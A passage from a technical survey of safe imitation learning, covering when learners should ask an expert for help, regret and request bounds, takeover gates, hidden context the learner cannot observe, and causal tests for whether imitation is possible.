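The guarantee compares the learner with the expert, so it doesn't ensure safety if the expert is reckless. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no expert is nearly always safe in a dangerous application, it may be better to avoid that application. The learner learns only from the expert's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

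### Local generalization

Answers about past situations help only if they say something about new ones. Let π(*x*) be the expert's action for the current input *x*, and *x*′ an earlier input. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖.

The left side is the change in the chance of survival if the learner does now what the expert did then. With *L* = 0.1 and two inputs 0.02 apart, copying the old action adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. The paper calls this property local generalization. In its example, a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, so ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe too.

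If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a program that measures only size. It can still hold for a better description of the X-ray that puts the two spots far apart. The learner can work without being given that description or the value of *L*, but it needs a reliable measure of how far the current input is from earlier ones. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the expert were fatal, however familiar the situation, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this with few requests, even for simple experts.

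### When few requests make catastrophe nearly certain

Local generalization alone is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose share of requests goes to zero has regret that grows without limit on some problems. This holds even if the expert is perfectly safe, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoffs never change.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into a large number *f* of equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is *L*/(2*f*). Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

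Suppose *L* is 1 and the learner makes 10,000 requests in a million steps. The proof then uses 100,000 sections. The requests reach at most 10,000 of them, so about 900,000 steps fall in sections where the learner has no information. It guesses wrong in about half of those steps, at an average risk of 2.5 in a million each. The risks add up to about 1.1, which leaves a 32% chance of survival. With only 100 requests, the proof would use 10,000 larger and more dangerous sections, and the learner's chance of survival would be about 4 in a million.

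The number of sections must be between the number of requests and the number of steps. If there were fewer sections than requests, the learner could ask about every section. With a million sections for a million steps, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the learner would have at least a 61% chance of surviving, even if every guess were wrong.

### Following a learner until the situation is unfamiliar

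The construction works because the expert's behaviour in the sections follows no pattern. To exclude such experts, Plaut and colleagues assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. For policies that choose between two actions, this is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For example, suppose each driver in a class brakes whenever the gap ahead is below a fixed distance, and this distance varies between drivers. The class has a VC dimension of 1 because, for any one gap, some drivers brake and others don't, but with two different gaps, any driver who brakes at the larger also brakes at the smaller.

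The inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that no small group of them is much more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement, even an adversary may choose the inputs. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It draws up a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weight.
2. At each step, with a fixed probability, it asks the expert as a random check. Policies that would have acted differently lose weight.
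3. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this policy proposes.
4. It looks through the inputs that it earlier found unfamiliar and finds the nearest one for which the expert chose the proposed action.
5. If that input is farther away than a threshold *r*, it asks the expert and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

Step 4 ignores examples with a different action, however close they are. If the learner proposes to steer and the expert braked in a nearly identical situation, that example is no evidence that steering is safe. The nearest example of steering may be far away, in which case the learner has to ask for help.

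The random checks limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the threshold limits the risk of each mistake to *Lr*. The safety proof multiplies these two limits. CRSAIL also measures the distance to known examples, but uses it only to choose which states the expert should label afterwards.

### What the rates mean for a million steps

For inputs described by *n* numbers, the expected number of requests grows as *T* to the power of (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), and the regret shrinks as *T* to the power of −1/(2*n* + 1). Both rates leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

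With *n* = 1 and a million steps, the first exponent is 5/6, which gives 100,000 requests. The algorithm checks at random in 10% of steps and uses a threshold of 0.0001. It makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.0001 if *L* is 1, so the learner's total risk exceeds the expert's by at most about 1 percentage point. With *n* = 10, the exponent is 41/42, which gives about 720,000 requests. The threshold is 0.27, because covering ten dimensions more finely would take too many examples. The learner makes about two mistakes, but each may carry a risk of up to 27%.

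*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) reduced the exponent for requests to (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), with regret shrinking as *T* to the power of −1/(2*n* + 2). The table applies both sets of rates to a million steps, with *L* = 1. The last row has as many inputs as ALVINN's 30 by 32 camera image.

| Numbers per input | Requests, original rates | Added risk, at most | Requests, newer rates | Added risk, at most |
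|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 251,000 | 6% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% | 534,000 | 53% |
| 960 | 996,000 | 99% | 993,000 | 99% |

In one dimension, the newer algorithm makes a third as many requests for help as the older one, but its guarantee allows three times the risk. In ten dimensions, the expert handles more than half of the steps, and the guarantee still allows catastrophe to be likely. For even a tiny image, the expert handles almost every step, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

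In high dimensions, longer runs hardly reduce the share of steps with a request for help. Under the newer rates, that share falls to 10% after 10,000 steps in one dimension, but in ten dimensions it takes 10²² steps, or about 30 trillion years at ten decisions a second.

The constants make the problem worse. The bound on requests includes the largest distance between any two inputs, raised to the power of *n*. If each input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, that distance can be √10, and its tenth power is 100,000. A large *L* is just as much of a problem. Near a cliff edge, where moving a few centimetres can make the car fall, *L* might be 100, and the 1% in the first row would become 100%.

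These figures are upper limits on the number of requests the algorithms need, and nobody has ruled out a better algorithm that needs fewer. Real images also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a program that reduced each image to a few relevant numbers could need far fewer requests. But the guarantee would then depend on whether those numbers capture everything that matters for safety. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is an unsolved problem. They expect demonstrations recorded in advance to help a great deal, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own requests.

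Similar questions come up outside robotics. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) study systems based on language models that either call a costly expert to classify a text or guess without learning whether they were right. They say that researchers have a limited understanding of how to minimise such calls while keeping strong guarantees against errors.

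If no expert is available, a learner may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), the learner can abstain or follow a baseline policy, and it abstains when an input looks unfamiliar. When inputs are drawn at random from a fixed source, its average regret goes to zero even though a single mistake can be arbitrarily harmful. But it can't learn anything useful if every input is unfamiliar, and its regret again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions. Doing nothing must also be safe, as it is for a robot arm at rest but not for a car on a motorway.

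### Irreversible environments with reward

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* therefore adds a reward between 0 and 1 for each step, in an environment where entering some states cannot be undone. In the simplest case, one action leads to "Heaven", where every later step earns a high reward, and the other leads to "Hell", where every later step earns a low one. Without help, the learner can only find out which is which by trying one, and that may trap it in Hell.

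Some earlier theory avoids this problem by judging the learner only on the states it reaches. A learner in Hell then counts as successful, because nothing it could do there would be better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's run with a separate run by the expert from the same starting state. If the expert goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the difference counts against the learner at every later step.

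The learner's shortfall in reward can be split into two parts. The first is how much worse the learner's states are than the expert's, if the expert acts from both. The second is how much worse the learner's actions are in the states it reaches. Local generalization now requires that doing what the expert did in a similar state lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state as it did for the expert.

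The learner needs no new algorithm for this. It never observes the risk of its actions, so it can't adapt to a particular definition of catastrophe, and the earlier guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. One such definition is ending up in worse states than the expert would. If the total chance of this is small, the expected loss is at most about that chance times the length of the run. With *n* = 1 and *L* = 1, the 3% chance from the table limits the expected loss to about 32,000 out of a possible reward of one million. With *n* = 10, the limit is 534,000.

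Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that a learner can earn nearly the expert's reward while needing less and less help in an unknown environment with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Its rates are poor, and constructing the list of policies it needs to approximate the whole class takes a great deal of computation.

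### Delegative reinforcement learning

Far fewer requests can be enough if the learner starts out knowing more. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the expert, and one hypothesis is true. A trap is a state that permanently reduces the reward the learner can earn. The expert must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with more than some minimum probability in every state.

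The learner works in intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks for any remaining hypothesis under which the expert would never take that action. If it finds one, the action might lead into a trap, so the expert acts instead. The learner updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. As in the Bayesian imitator, a higher threshold reduces requests for help but makes the learner more likely to discard the true hypothesis.

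Unlike an imitator, this learner can do better than its expert. Suppose all the actions are safe and differ only in reward. An expert who acts at random then meets both conditions, and the learner still finds the best action. The expert only has to show which actions are safe, and the learner uses the rewards to find the best one.

Kosoy measures the length of a task by a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the number of requests grows as the fourth root of that horizon. For a horizon of a million steps, the fourth root is about 32, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands in the table above.

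But that figure leaves out large factors. Kosoy's worst-case bound multiplies it by the fourth root of *N*⁶(ln *N*)³(1/*p* + |*A*|)³, where *N* is the number of hypotheses, *p* the expert's minimum probability of taking the best action, and |*A*| the number of actions. With ten hypotheses, two actions and *p* = 0.1, the 32 requests become about 12,000. If the unspecified constant is 1, the corresponding bound on regret is at least 2.3. The maximum regret is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this horizon. A real driving problem would need far more than ten hypotheses.

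### Fewer labels when the learner can start again

Other work needs few requests because mistakes during training do no lasting harm. In *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), the learner practises in a simulator and chooses which states the expert should label. The expert labels each one with an action, but nobody carries it out. The choice of states matters because a label is useless when no action can help, for example when a simulated bicycle is already falling and can't be saved.

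Their algorithm, RAIL, trains a series of policies. In each round, it passes unlabelled states from runs of the previous policy to an active learner, which requests only the labels it can't infer. Suppose the expert brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and earlier labels place that distance between 20 and 30 metres. The learner then needs no labels for obstacles at 10 or 50 metres, and each label for an obstacle between 20 and 30 metres narrows the range.

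In 2014, the best bound that Judah and colleagues knew of for ordinary demonstrations was on the order of *T*³/ε labels, for runs of *T* steps and a permitted loss of reward ε. RAIL needs on the order of *T* log(*T*³/ε) labels if the states on which the remaining policies disagree become rare quickly enough as those policies get more accurate. With runs of 100 steps and a permitted loss of 1, that is about 1,400 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants. The later analysis of cloning by Foster and colleagues lowers the figure for demonstrations to about 10,000, so RAIL saves less than it seemed to in 2014. If the disagreements don't become rare quickly enough, RAIL's bound is up to *T* times the 2014 bound for demonstrations.

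These results assume an expert who always gives the same answer in the same state. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows for an expert whose answers are partly random. The learner tries to match the expert's most likely action. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the expert's two most likely actions. If the expert brakes 90% of the time and steers 10%, the margin is 0.8. If the split is 52% to 48%, the margin is 0.04.

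The learner acts first and then decides whether to request a label. It estimates the margin and calculates how far off the estimate could be, given the models that still fit the expert's earlier answers. It requests a label if the error could be large enough to change which action ranks highest. The learner therefore needs few labels to establish a clear preference, but may need many when actions are nearly tied.

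In the simplest case, where each run has one step and every margin is above some minimum, the bound on labels is proportional to one over the square of that minimum. Lowering the minimum from 0.8 to 0.04 multiplies this factor by 400. If some margins are smaller than the minimum, the bound also includes the number of times they occur. For longer runs, Sekhari and colleagues count these smaller margins only on the path that an expert without random errors would take. This is useful because a driver may have no clear preference in strange situations that only a poor learner gets into.

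Some problems require many labels even without near ties. Sekhari and colleagues construct one in which any algorithm that requests fewer than √*T* labels in *T* rounds makes at least √*T* more errors than the best policy. Over a million rounds, an algorithm that requests fewer than 1,000 labels makes at least 1,000 additional errors.

They also show that with a partly random expert, learning from recorded demonstrations alone can be infeasible. In one problem, the number of demonstrations needed doubles with each additional step, so runs of 50 steps would take on the order of 10¹⁵. This is consistent with the favourable results for cloning by Foster and colleagues, because the learner here has a different goal, which is to do better than the demonstrations by removing the expert's random errors.

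### The assumptions compared

In the table, *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of values that describe an input. The rates leave out constants and logarithms.

| Work | The expert | The environment and the learner's knowledge | What happens to the expert's action | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Policy in a known class that is simple enough to learn | No resets; local generalization of risk; exact distances between inputs | Carried out | *T* to the power of (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) |
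| Plaut and colleagues, with reward | The same | No resets; local generalization of what happens next; exact distances | Carried out in unfamiliar states, only recorded in random checks elsewhere | *T* to the power of (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap; sometimes takes the best action in every state | No resets; finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, one of them true | Carried out | Fourth root of the effective horizon |
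| Judah and colleagues | Always gives the same answer; policy in a known class | A simulator that can restart | Only recorded | *T* log(*T*³/ε) in favourable cases |
| Sekhari and colleagues | Partly random, but described by a known class of models | Separate runs with a fresh start each time | Only recorded, after the learner has acted | More with small margins and frequent near ties |

The last two designs can't protect anyone during training, since the learner has already acted by the time a label arrives. They treat a crash as losing at most the reward of one run. The other three do protect against irreversible harm, but they need either very many requests or a short list of hypotheses that includes the true one. All five also assume that the learner observes everything the expert's choice depends on. If the expert can see a pedestrian whom the learner's camera misses, two situations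 that require different actions may look identical to the learner, and it couldn't use any measure of distance between its inputs to recognize that it should ask for help.

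## What the demonstrations and the learner's observations must contain

### A safety margin around danger

Gates that measure doubt or distance detect unfamiliar states, which need not be dangerous. In EnsembleDAgger, Menda and colleagues link unfamiliarity to danger by assuming that the expert avoids failure and rarely goes near it. A state unlike any in the expert's runs is then more likely to be close to failure. For example, if the expert driver always stays at least a metre from the kerb, the demonstrations contain no states closer than that. The ensemble's networks will tend to disagree there, and the gate will hand control to the driver.

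The assumption fails if the task leads past danger. Menda and colleagues mention "bottleneck" states, where the expert often has to pass close to harm to reach the goal. Suppose a car 2 metres wide has to drive between two posts 2.6 metres apart, which leaves 30 cm on each side. Every demonstration goes between the posts, so the learner has plenty of data there. But its camera image is too coarse for it to locate the posts exactly, and its five networks would put the car 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 cm to the left of the centre. Because they agree to within a few centimetres, doubt is low, the gate doesn't call the driver, and the car hits the post. In the empty field beside the road, where no demonstration went, the networks may disagree by metres, and the gate then calls the driver although there is nothing to hit.

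A discrepancy limit below 31 cm would catch the error, but the gate would then need the driver's action at every step. Menda and colleagues would ideally let the learner depart further from the expert in more familiar states. That would make things worse at the posts, because the limit would be loosest where the car has least room. ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success does not depend on a safety margin, and TubeDAgger's permitted region narrows where the expert's runs converge.

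When the expert keeps a wider margin from danger, unfamiliarity works better as a warning to the learner, but the demonstrations contain fewer examples of getting out of trouble.

### Whether the expert can still prevent the harm

A call to the expert is useless once nobody can prevent the harm. A state is recoverable if the expert, acting alone from then on, would avoid failure. In Menda and colleagues' pendulum task, the recoverable states form the expert's basin of attraction, the set of states from which the expert's torque formula brings the pendulum to its balance point.

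The state must still be recoverable, under current conditions, when the expert's first action takes effect, which is later than when the gate calls the expert. At 72 km/h, a car whose driver takes 2 seconds to respond needs 65 metres to stop on a dry road. On ice, where it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 140 metres. A gate that calls the driver at 80 metres therefore leaves enough room on a dry road but not on ice, and if no sensor measures the road's grip, the gate receives the same inputs in both cases.

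The theory measures recoverability as an amount. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, define a constant *H*, which is close to the quantity *u* in DAgger's guarantee. In simplified form,

*H* = max |*Q*(*s*, *a*, *c*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*′, *c*)]|,

where *Q* is the total reward if the expert takes over after the given action, *a* is any action, *a*′ is the expert's own choice, and the maximum runs over all states *s*, actions *a* and hidden contexts *c*. If a robot drops a block and the expert needs five steps to pick it up, that mistake costs about 5. If the robot breaks a vase that it needs for the rest of a 1,000-step run, the mistake costs up to 1,000.

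In the long run, a learner that trains on its own runs falls short of the expert by at most ε*H* per step, where ε measures how much its actions still differ from the expert's. With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.05 for the block and 10 for the vase. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the shortfall cannot exceed 2 anyway, and the limit for the vase guarantees nothing.

If the expert cannot recover from the state in which it takes over, the takeover data also lose their value. The dataset then records the expert's last actions before a crash as correct behaviour for that situation, although no action could have prevented the crash.

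Cohen and colleagues do not need to assume that the expert can repair mistakes, because their Bayesian imitator limits the probability of a mistake relative to what it would be if the expert had been in control all along. But that comparison also depends on a condition about what the learner can observe.

### A pedestrian only the driver can see

The following case is an illustration, not an experiment. A driver passes the same side street many times. In one out of ten approaches, she sees a pedestrian about to step into the road, and brakes. A parked van hides the pedestrian from the learner's camera, so all ten situations look identical to the learner. The pedestrian is hidden context. Let 1 stand for braking and 0 for driving on, and suppose that the learner has trained on a large number of these approaches. The gates then respond as follows when a pedestrian appears:

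- An ensemble that minimises squared error has learned the average, 0.1. If its five networks output 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, their variance is 0.00004, far below the 0.001 that EnsembleDAgger allowed in the pendulum task. The gate doesn't call, and more data of this kind would only bring the networks closer together.
- A model that predicts discrepancy from the image, like SafeDAgger's, doesn't call either. If a difference of more than 0.2 counts as unsafe, the learner's 0.1 is close enough to the driver's action in nine cases out of ten, so the model rates the image as safe.
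- The Bayesian imitator has settled on models of a driver who brakes at random. They all give driving on a probability of 0.9 and braking 0.1. The minimum rule leaves 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 for the expert, so the imitator doesn't ask.
- A rule that knows the driver's actual action compares her 1 with the learner's 0.1 and gives her control.
- A driver who is watching the road sees the pedestrian and takes over, provided that she reacts in time.

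In 100 approaches with ten pedestrians, the Bayesian imitator brakes about ten times, as often as the driver does. But it brakes at random, so on average it stops for only one of the ten pedestrians.

This doesn't contradict the safety theorems, because they assume that the expert and the imitator choose their actions from the same history of actions and observations, and the pedestrian is not in that history. The theorems' limit on single actions still holds, since the probability of driving on is 90% whether the driver or the imitator is in control. But the limit on events fails, because the probability of driving on while a pedestrian is in the way is zero with the driver and 9% with the imitator. Adding models to the list would not help, because those already on it predict the driver's behaviour as well as the camera image allows.

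The last two gates work only because the driver has her own view of the road. A remote operator who watches the learner's camera feed would miss the pedestrian too. Osa and colleagues point out that the expert can also lack information that the learner has. A person who guides a robot's arm by hand may demonstrate a poor grasp because they can't see what the robot's sensors detect.

Training on the takeovers doesn't shrink this failure region, because each one adds an image labelled "brake" to many identical images labelled "drive on". If the training gives corrections half the total weight, as some methods do, the learner brakes at roughly half strength on every approach, which is too weak to protect a pedestrian and unnecessary when the pavement is empty. Osa and colleagues describe a similar error in which a robot copies a person's detour around an obstacle it can't perceive, then makes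 the same detour when nothing is there.

### An uncertainty gate with limited sensors

*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) presents a gate that accounts for missing information. The paper distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from incomplete sensing and would remain even with unlimited data. The learner's uncertainty about the driver's braking at the side street is aleatoric, and an ordinary ensemble measures only epistemic uncertainty.

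Their network measures epistemic uncertainty with dropout. For aleatoric uncertainty, it outputs a variance σ² alongside its action μ, and training minimises

Σ [(*y* − μ)²/σ² + log σ²],

where *y* is the expert's action. Claiming a large variance makes errors cheaper but adds to the second term, so the network does best by stating the true spread. At the side street, the loss is lowest when μ is 0.1 and σ² is 0.09. That is more than 2,000 times the ensemble's variance, so a gate that includes it could call the driver. But it would call her on all ten approaches, because the image is the same each time. Such a gate can learn that something is missing at this street, but not when it matters.

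Lee and colleagues used a model predictive controller as the expert, a program that repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first action of each plan. The expert always received the full state, while the learner received only images in two of the tests.

The algorithm set the threshold by trial and error. It drew several thresholds from a normal distribution, ran the task with each, kept the best and drew new ones around them. A run earned one point for every step with the learner in control and a large bonus for success. Without the points for learner control, the best threshold would have been zero, with the expert doing everything. Locating the point where failures begin requires some runs to fail, so this method needs a simulator.

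In the first task, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it. When the learner had the full state, Lee and colleagues disturbed it by suddenly cutting the cart's mass from 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. When the learner had only images and had to infer speeds from them, they added an object absent from the training images. The learner had to give up control while the expert could still save the pole, and the algorithm found thresholds that allowed this. In the second task, a simulated one-fifth-scale car drove round a track at 5 metres per second using a single camera. When an unfamiliar obstacle came into view, uncertainty rose and the expert took over in time to avoid it.

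These tests combined partial observation with unfamiliar objects, but in the tests with images the learner's camera could see the source of the trouble. A pedestrian hidden behind a van would not change the image. The gate's response also depended on appearance. Larger objects in the cart-pole images caused more uncertainty, and colour had such a strong effect that Lee and colleagues switched to greyscale. In the driving task, they found that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". At 5 metres per second, each half-second of delay leaves the expert 2.5 metres less in which to avoid the obstacle.

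### When history reveals the hidden context

The learner can infer some hidden context over time. For example, a driver may know that the car is heavily loaded, and a learner who doesn't know this could work it out after braking a few times. Swamy and colleagues studied when this is possible, starting with a problem involving a gambling machine with five arms.

One of the five arms, drawn at random at the start of each run, is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it receives a signal, "right" or "wrong", which is sometimes false. Nothing else changes between pulls, so the learner can try every arm without lasting harm.

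Swamy and colleagues compared two learners over 2,000 steps, with 100 trials for each setting. Both knew how an expert would behave for each possible correct arm, and both used the full history of pulls and signals. They differed only in how they updated their beliefs about the correct arm *c*. The first used the formula that suits the expert's recorded runs:

*p*(*c* | history) ∝ *p*(*c*) × ∏ πᴱ(*a*ᵢ | *c*, *s*ᵢ) × *P*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *c*).

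Here πᴱ is the probability that the expert would choose action *a*ᵢ, and *P* is the probability of what happened next. The second learner left out πᴱ. An expert's choice of arm is evidence about which arm is correct, but the learner's choice is not, because the learner didn't know the answer.

#### Copying one's own past actions

Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is false 30% of the time. The learner starts by pulling arm 1 at random and gets the signal "wrong". Its beliefs are then:

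| Correct arm | Own pull counted as the expert's | Own pull not counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 79% | 10% |
| Each other arm | 5% | 23% |

The first learner is now fairly sure of arm 1, even though it chose that arm at random and received a "wrong" signal. It will therefore probably pull arm 1 again. Each time it does, its own choice makes arm 1 look 36 times more likely relative to any other arm (0.9/0.025), while a "wrong" signal makes it look only 2.3 times less likely (0.7/0.3). Its confidence in arm 1 therefore grows with each pull, even if every signal is "wrong".

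Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In the settings where it occurred, the first learner kept pulling its first arm and was right in only one run out of five, no better than guessing. Small changes in the error rates of the expert or the signal could make this learner fail where it had matched the expert. It worked with a wider range of signals when the expert was less reliable, because the factor of 36 in the formula was then smaller. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the factor would shrink to 6, and fairly reliable signals could outweigh it. The second learner matched the expert in every setting except where the signal was false exactly half the time and so carried no information.

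More demonstrations would not have helped the first learner, because both learners already knew how the expert behaves. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern in driving systems, which kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command when they received it as input.

#### What has to hold

Swamy and colleagues prove that methods such as DAgger, which train on the learner's own runs, can match the expert's average reward in the long run if three conditions hold. The history must eventually reveal the context, the learner's policy must be able to use it, and the expert must be able to recover from early mistakes with limited loss of reward. When the learner trains only on recorded demonstrations, their bound adds up the errors of the whole run, including the early ones, and they construct problems in which early errors keep reducing the learner's reward.

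The pedestrian case fails the first condition because the pedestrian behind the van matters for a few seconds and earlier images show no sign of them. A load, by contrast, stays in the car for the whole trip.

An average over an unlimited run is also unaffected by anything that happens before the learner has identified the context. This doesn't matter when the learner is choosing between gambling arms, but a heavily loaded car could crash the first time the learner tries to brake. In a takeover design, the expert could stay in control during this early period, but a gate would have to detect that the context was still unknown.

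Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on two simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed. One learner was told only whether it was above or below the target, and another was told the target at step 200. Giving a cloned policy its last five steps as extra input made it perform worse. DAgger's performance did not drop when it was given the same history, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without history. Each result comes from only four runs, and the history covered only five steps.

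Some experts rely on much longer histories. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) cloned a program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the world. Longer histories improved predictions of the program's moves, up to 4,096 steps. Predictions improved further when the learner could see the player's inventory, which the program uses but earlier researchers had often left out. Even with up to 55 billion recorded steps, their best learner scored 7,784, while the games it learned from averaged 17,274. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that missing information may be one reason for the gap. However, their tests of memory and inventory measured predictions on the expert's own games. A latching policy, which repeats the last action, can score well on that measure if the expert's actions rarely change, but it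 fails when it has to act by itself.

### Recording who chose each action

During a run with takeovers, the expert chooses some actions and the learner chooses others. To draw the right conclusions from this history, the learner must include πᴱ for the expert's actions and leave it out for its own, so the software has to record who chose each action. Cohen and colleagues define a history so that each step includes a marker, which is 1 if the expert chose the action and 0 if the imitator did.

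Suppose the car has been braking for the last second. If the driver is braking, she has probably seen something, and the learner should predict that she will continue. If the learner started braking because of a false alarm, the braking is no reason to continue. A network that receives past actions without a marker showing who chose them can't distinguish these cases. It may keep braking for a hazard that doesn't exist or, after a takeover, treat its own earlier decision to drive on as a sign that the driver thought the road was clear.

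The problem doesn't arise for a policy that uses only the current observation, but such a policy also can't discover hidden context from history. A designer who adds memory so that the policy can discover this context also has to add the marker to avoid the problem.

### When imitation is possible at all

Information hidden from the learner is a problem when it affects both the expert's action and the result of that action. But if a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to her mood, a learner that can't observe her mood will do just as well by picking a lane at random in the same proportions.

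Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turned this into an exact test for a single decision. It uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it influences:

1. Delete the arrows that leave the expert's action, so that the action no longer affects the result.
2. Look for a set of variables that the learner can observe before acting and that accounts for every remaining connection between the action and the result.
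3. If there is such a set, copy how often the expert chose each action for each combination of its values.

This is the π-backdoor criterion. If a suitable set exists, the learner's results will match the expert's. If none exists, no policy can be guaranteed to match them in every environment that fits the diagram, though a particular dataset may still make a match possible. A learner that observes everything the expert's decision depends on always meets the criterion, which is why cloning works in that case.

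One example uses drone films of motorway traffic, which show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers use to decide whether to slow down. This case fails the test because the tail light affects both the driver's action and whether that action is right. In a version where every variable has two values, the driver is always right and scores 1. A learner that copies her perfectly, given what the films show, scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the result, the case would pass the test.

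#### Several decisions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extended the test to a series of decisions. In one example, a driver reacts to car horns, but the learner has no microphone. With front, rear and side cameras, the learner can work out from the surrounding cars when a horn would sound, and can match the driver exactly. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5. So the learner doesn't need the same sensors as the expert, as long as its own sensors capture the same relevant facts.

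The extended test checks decisions from last to first, replacing all later decisions with the learner's own before it checks each one. The order matters because an expert's actions can depend on each other through something hidden. In another example, the expert's second action is right only when paired with a first action that used hidden information. The learner can see everything that determines the second action and copy it perfectly, but it can't reproduce the first, so the pair fails half the time.

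Recordings of takeovers could have the same weakness. If a driver changes lanes because of something only she has seen and then accelerates, the acceleration may be wrong for a learner that is still in the old lane.

A decision also passes the test if it no longer affects the result once the learner has made its later decisions. For instance, a car may approach a barrier at the wrong speed because its camera missed a sign, but that speed may not matter if the camera can see the barrier and the car stops there completely.

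Either test requires someone to draw the diagram, including the variables that nobody recorded. Both tests concern a learner that acts without the expert. If they fail, a takeover system can still be safe while a driver with her own view of the road is watching, but there is no reason to expect that she can eventually stop watching.

### Teachers that know more than their students

Researchers often create hidden context on purpose. They train a program in simulation with complete information, because that is easier, and then use it as the expert for a learner that has only cameras or other limited sensors. They usually call the program the teacher and the learner the student.

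*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) calculates how often a student can agree with such a teacher. The student agrees most often if it chooses the teacher's most frequent action for each observation. The average frequency of that action is therefore a ceiling on agreement, which a larger network or longer training cannot raise. One can estimate the ceiling by counting how often the teacher chose the same action across the recorded observations nearest to a given one. In the pedestrian case, the student reaches the ceiling of 90% by never braking, and the 10% of cases where it disagrees with the teacher all involve pedestrians.

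According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), the student can match the teacher completely if the teacher's additional information makes no difference to the teacher's action once the student's observation is known. One of the paper's test tasks shows how this condition can fail even when the student could have found out what it needed. Both move across a grid towards a goal. The teacher sees all the neighbouring squares and never has to turn round, while the student sees only the three squares in front of it and has to turn to look. The teacher therefore never demonstrates turning to look, and calling it to take over wouldn't produce an example either.

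Their method, which shares only its name with Judah and colleagues' algorithm, limits the teacher instead of correcting the student. Two networks translate the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists match when both observations come from the same moment and differ when they don't, which should leave only the information that both have. The teacher learns the task from its lists, and the student then applies the same policy to its own. The task reward must not influence the translation, or information that only the teacher has would leak back in. Mammadov and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the gap between teacher and student in several simulated tasks. An earlier paper, *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), also hides the teacher's private information during training.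 *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares two experts that plan a search for an object, one that knows where every object is and one that searches room by room under uncertainty.

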